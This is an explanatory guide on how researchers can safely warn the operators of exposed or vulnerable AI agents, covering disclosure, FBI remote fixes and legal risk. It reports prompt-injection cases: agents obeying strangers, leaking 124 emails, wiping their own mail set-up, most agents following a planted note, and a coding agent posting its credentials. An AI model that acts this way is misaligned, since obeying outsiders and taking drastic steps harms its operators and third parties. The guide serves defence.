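The agent may also dismiss the warning. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected this as a trick, but they checked by asking the account that the email described as stolen, and neither seriously considered that the warning might be true. A real finder would look much the same to them, as a stranger with an urgent claim and no way to prove it.

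An agent that acts on a message can make things worse. The agents in the study obeyed most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. The same agent agreed to delete an email to protect a stranger's secret. It had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own mail set-up, but the email stayed on the provider's server. An agent that reads "your credentials are exposed" might take an equally drastic step. The researchers were looking for examples of failure and didn't measure how often such failures happen.

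Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) gives one rough measure of how often agents follow a stranger's note. The maintainer of a popular list of AI tools added a line to the project's contributor guide, promising faster treatment to automated agents that put three robot emojis in the title of their submission. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 submissions had the emojis. The maintainer guessed that another eight came from agents that hadn't followed the note, which would mean that about 72 per cent of the agents followed it.

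These agents had a reason to read the guide because they were submitting entries to the list. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* found that coding agents don't look for a project's documents unless told to, so a finder would do better to reply in a discussion the agent is already taking part in.

Glama's note was a prompt injection, though a harmless one, because it got strangers' agents to do something their operators hadn't asked for. A security warning can easily become one too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that hostile instructions in a file, photo or search result could in theory make OpenClaw change its own settings or code. A finder could use the same method to tell an agent to close its control panel, but that would mean taking control of a stranger's system, and the agent might do it badly.

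A finder can write a safer message by addressing it to the operator and asking the agent only to pass it on. It might read: "For the person who runs this account: please email me at the address on my profile." It shouldn't mention a flaw, because anyone can read it, and it shouldn't include a link or a sample attack.

### Repairing a stranger's agent

A finder who can open an agent's control panel can probably also change its settings. Governments have made repairs like this on strangers' machines with a court's permission.

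In April 2026, the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, in which the FBI sent commands to TP-Link routers in the United States that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The commands collected evidence, restored the routers' settings and closed the attackers' way in. The FBI had tested the commands extensively on the same hardware and software, and owners could undo the changes with a reset button. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* says the FBI changed thousands of routers without telling the owners first. The FBI then worked with internet providers to notify the owners.

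An earlier operation, against malicious software called Moobot, is closer to the problem of exposed agents. It temporarily blocked remote management of infected routers until their owners could regain control, according to the Justice Department. In another case, the FBI used nine warrants to delete a program called PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, the Justice Department reported. The FBI said it didn't warn the owners in advance because publicity might have let the hackers change their software and do more damage, according to The Stack.

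All these machines were already under attackers' control. US court rules let one judge authorise remote searches of computers across many districts if someone has already damaged them without permission. An agent that is only vulnerable wouldn't meet that condition.

Agents are also harder to repair safely than routers. The FBI could test its commands on identical routers, but two copies of OpenClaw may have different tools, permissions and jobs. Blocking the control panel might lock out the operator while the agent kept working and still had access to email and code. A private finder shouldn't attempt such repairs.

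An attack can often be stopped without touching the victim's machine. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how, around the start of September 2026, authorities seized internet domains linked to a network of infected computers. The Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers and response teams to help notify the victims. For an agent, the equivalent would be getting a site to remove the page or bug report that contains the hostile instructions.

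### The finder's own legal risk

Opening an exposed control panel might reveal the operator's name or email address, but it could also be a crime, even if the finder only wants to warn the owner. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation to obtain information, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar offence.

The risk grows with each step. Reading a page title in a scanning firm's results involves no contact with the machine. Loading a page the server shows to everyone is harder to classify, because a missing password may not count as permission. Guessing a token is much riskier because the finder gets past a barrier, even if OpenClaw accepts the single letter "a". Searching the operator's files or inbox for a name also exposes other people's private messages.

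Many companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their disclosure policy. This promise, called a safe harbour, covers only systems that the company has the right to let others test. OpenClaw's developers can't give anyone permission to access a stranger's laptop, and a cloud company's safe harbour for its own systems doesn't automatically cover its customers' agents. A finder who doesn't know who the operator is therefore probably has no safe harbour.

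Governments offer finders limited legal protection. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop the operator from suing. In France, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, a 2016 law protects people who report a flaw in good faith, but only if they report it to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and nobody else. A finder who also writes to the host and the model provider might lose that protection.

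The safest course is to use only what the agent shows everyone and to test the flaw on a separate copy. adnanthekhan did this with a copy of Cline's project and a personal model account.

### The coding agent, step by step

For the researcher who saw the pseudonymous coding agent post its own credentials, the exposed credentials are more urgent than the underlying flaw because anyone can copy them now. The flaw itself may take weeks to deal with.

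1. **Get the credentials cancelled.** The researcher saves a link to the public reply and notes the time, but doesn't try the credentials, even to see whose they are. Many keys begin with letters that identify the company that issued them, and that company can cancel the key without knowing the finder's name. If the company confirms that it has cancelled the right key, the immediate danger has passed. If the researcher can't identify the issuer, the next step becomes more urgent.

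2. **Tell the code-hosting site, on the same day.** The researcher asks it to hide the reply, remove the bug report with the hidden instructions, and forward a warning to the account's email address. If the operator answers, ordinary private disclosure can begin. But anyone who copied working credentials could pose as the operator, and might even pass a test that involves posting a phrase from the account. Until someone has cancelled them, the researcher should send only advice that is harmless in the wrong hands, such as "replace all your keys".

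3. **Check for misuse.** The researcher looks through the account's public activity for anything out of character, such as code that sends data to an unfamiliar address. If there are signs of an attack, the researcher immediately warns the affected projects and asks the site to suspend the account. If there are none, a private note to any project that lets the agent change its code without review is enough.

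4. **Try the remaining private routes within the first week.** These are the likely model provider, whose logs may last only 30 days, and a short public message that asks the operator to get in touch. A reply from the agent alone isn't evidence that the operator knows. A reply from a person who can describe the agent's private settings is better evidence, though a thief with enough access could do that too.

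5. **Find out whether other agents have the flaw.** If there are clues about which software the agent uses, the researcher can install a copy and repeat the attack with fake credentials. If it works with the default settings, the software's maker needs a report, and the usual 45 days make sense because someone can use them to write a patch. If it works only after the researcher gives the agent unusually broad access, the problem probably lies in this operator's settings.

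6. **Ask CERT/CC for help after two weeks of silence.** If the attack worked with default settings, CERT/CC has a product to coordinate on. If the evidence points to one operator's settings, it may decline, and the researcher should then ask the site again whether it delivered the warning. A confirmed delivery with no reply suggests that the operator is ignoring it, while a bounced email means that nobody has warned them.

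7. **Decide what to publish after 45 days.** If the account is still active and no maker is working on a repair, the researcher can describe the class of flaw and how to limit an agent's access, leaving out the account, the bug report and the exact wording of the attack. New evidence of exploitation would justify naming the account earlier, so that projects could block it. The full method should stay private unless defenders need it to recognise the attack.
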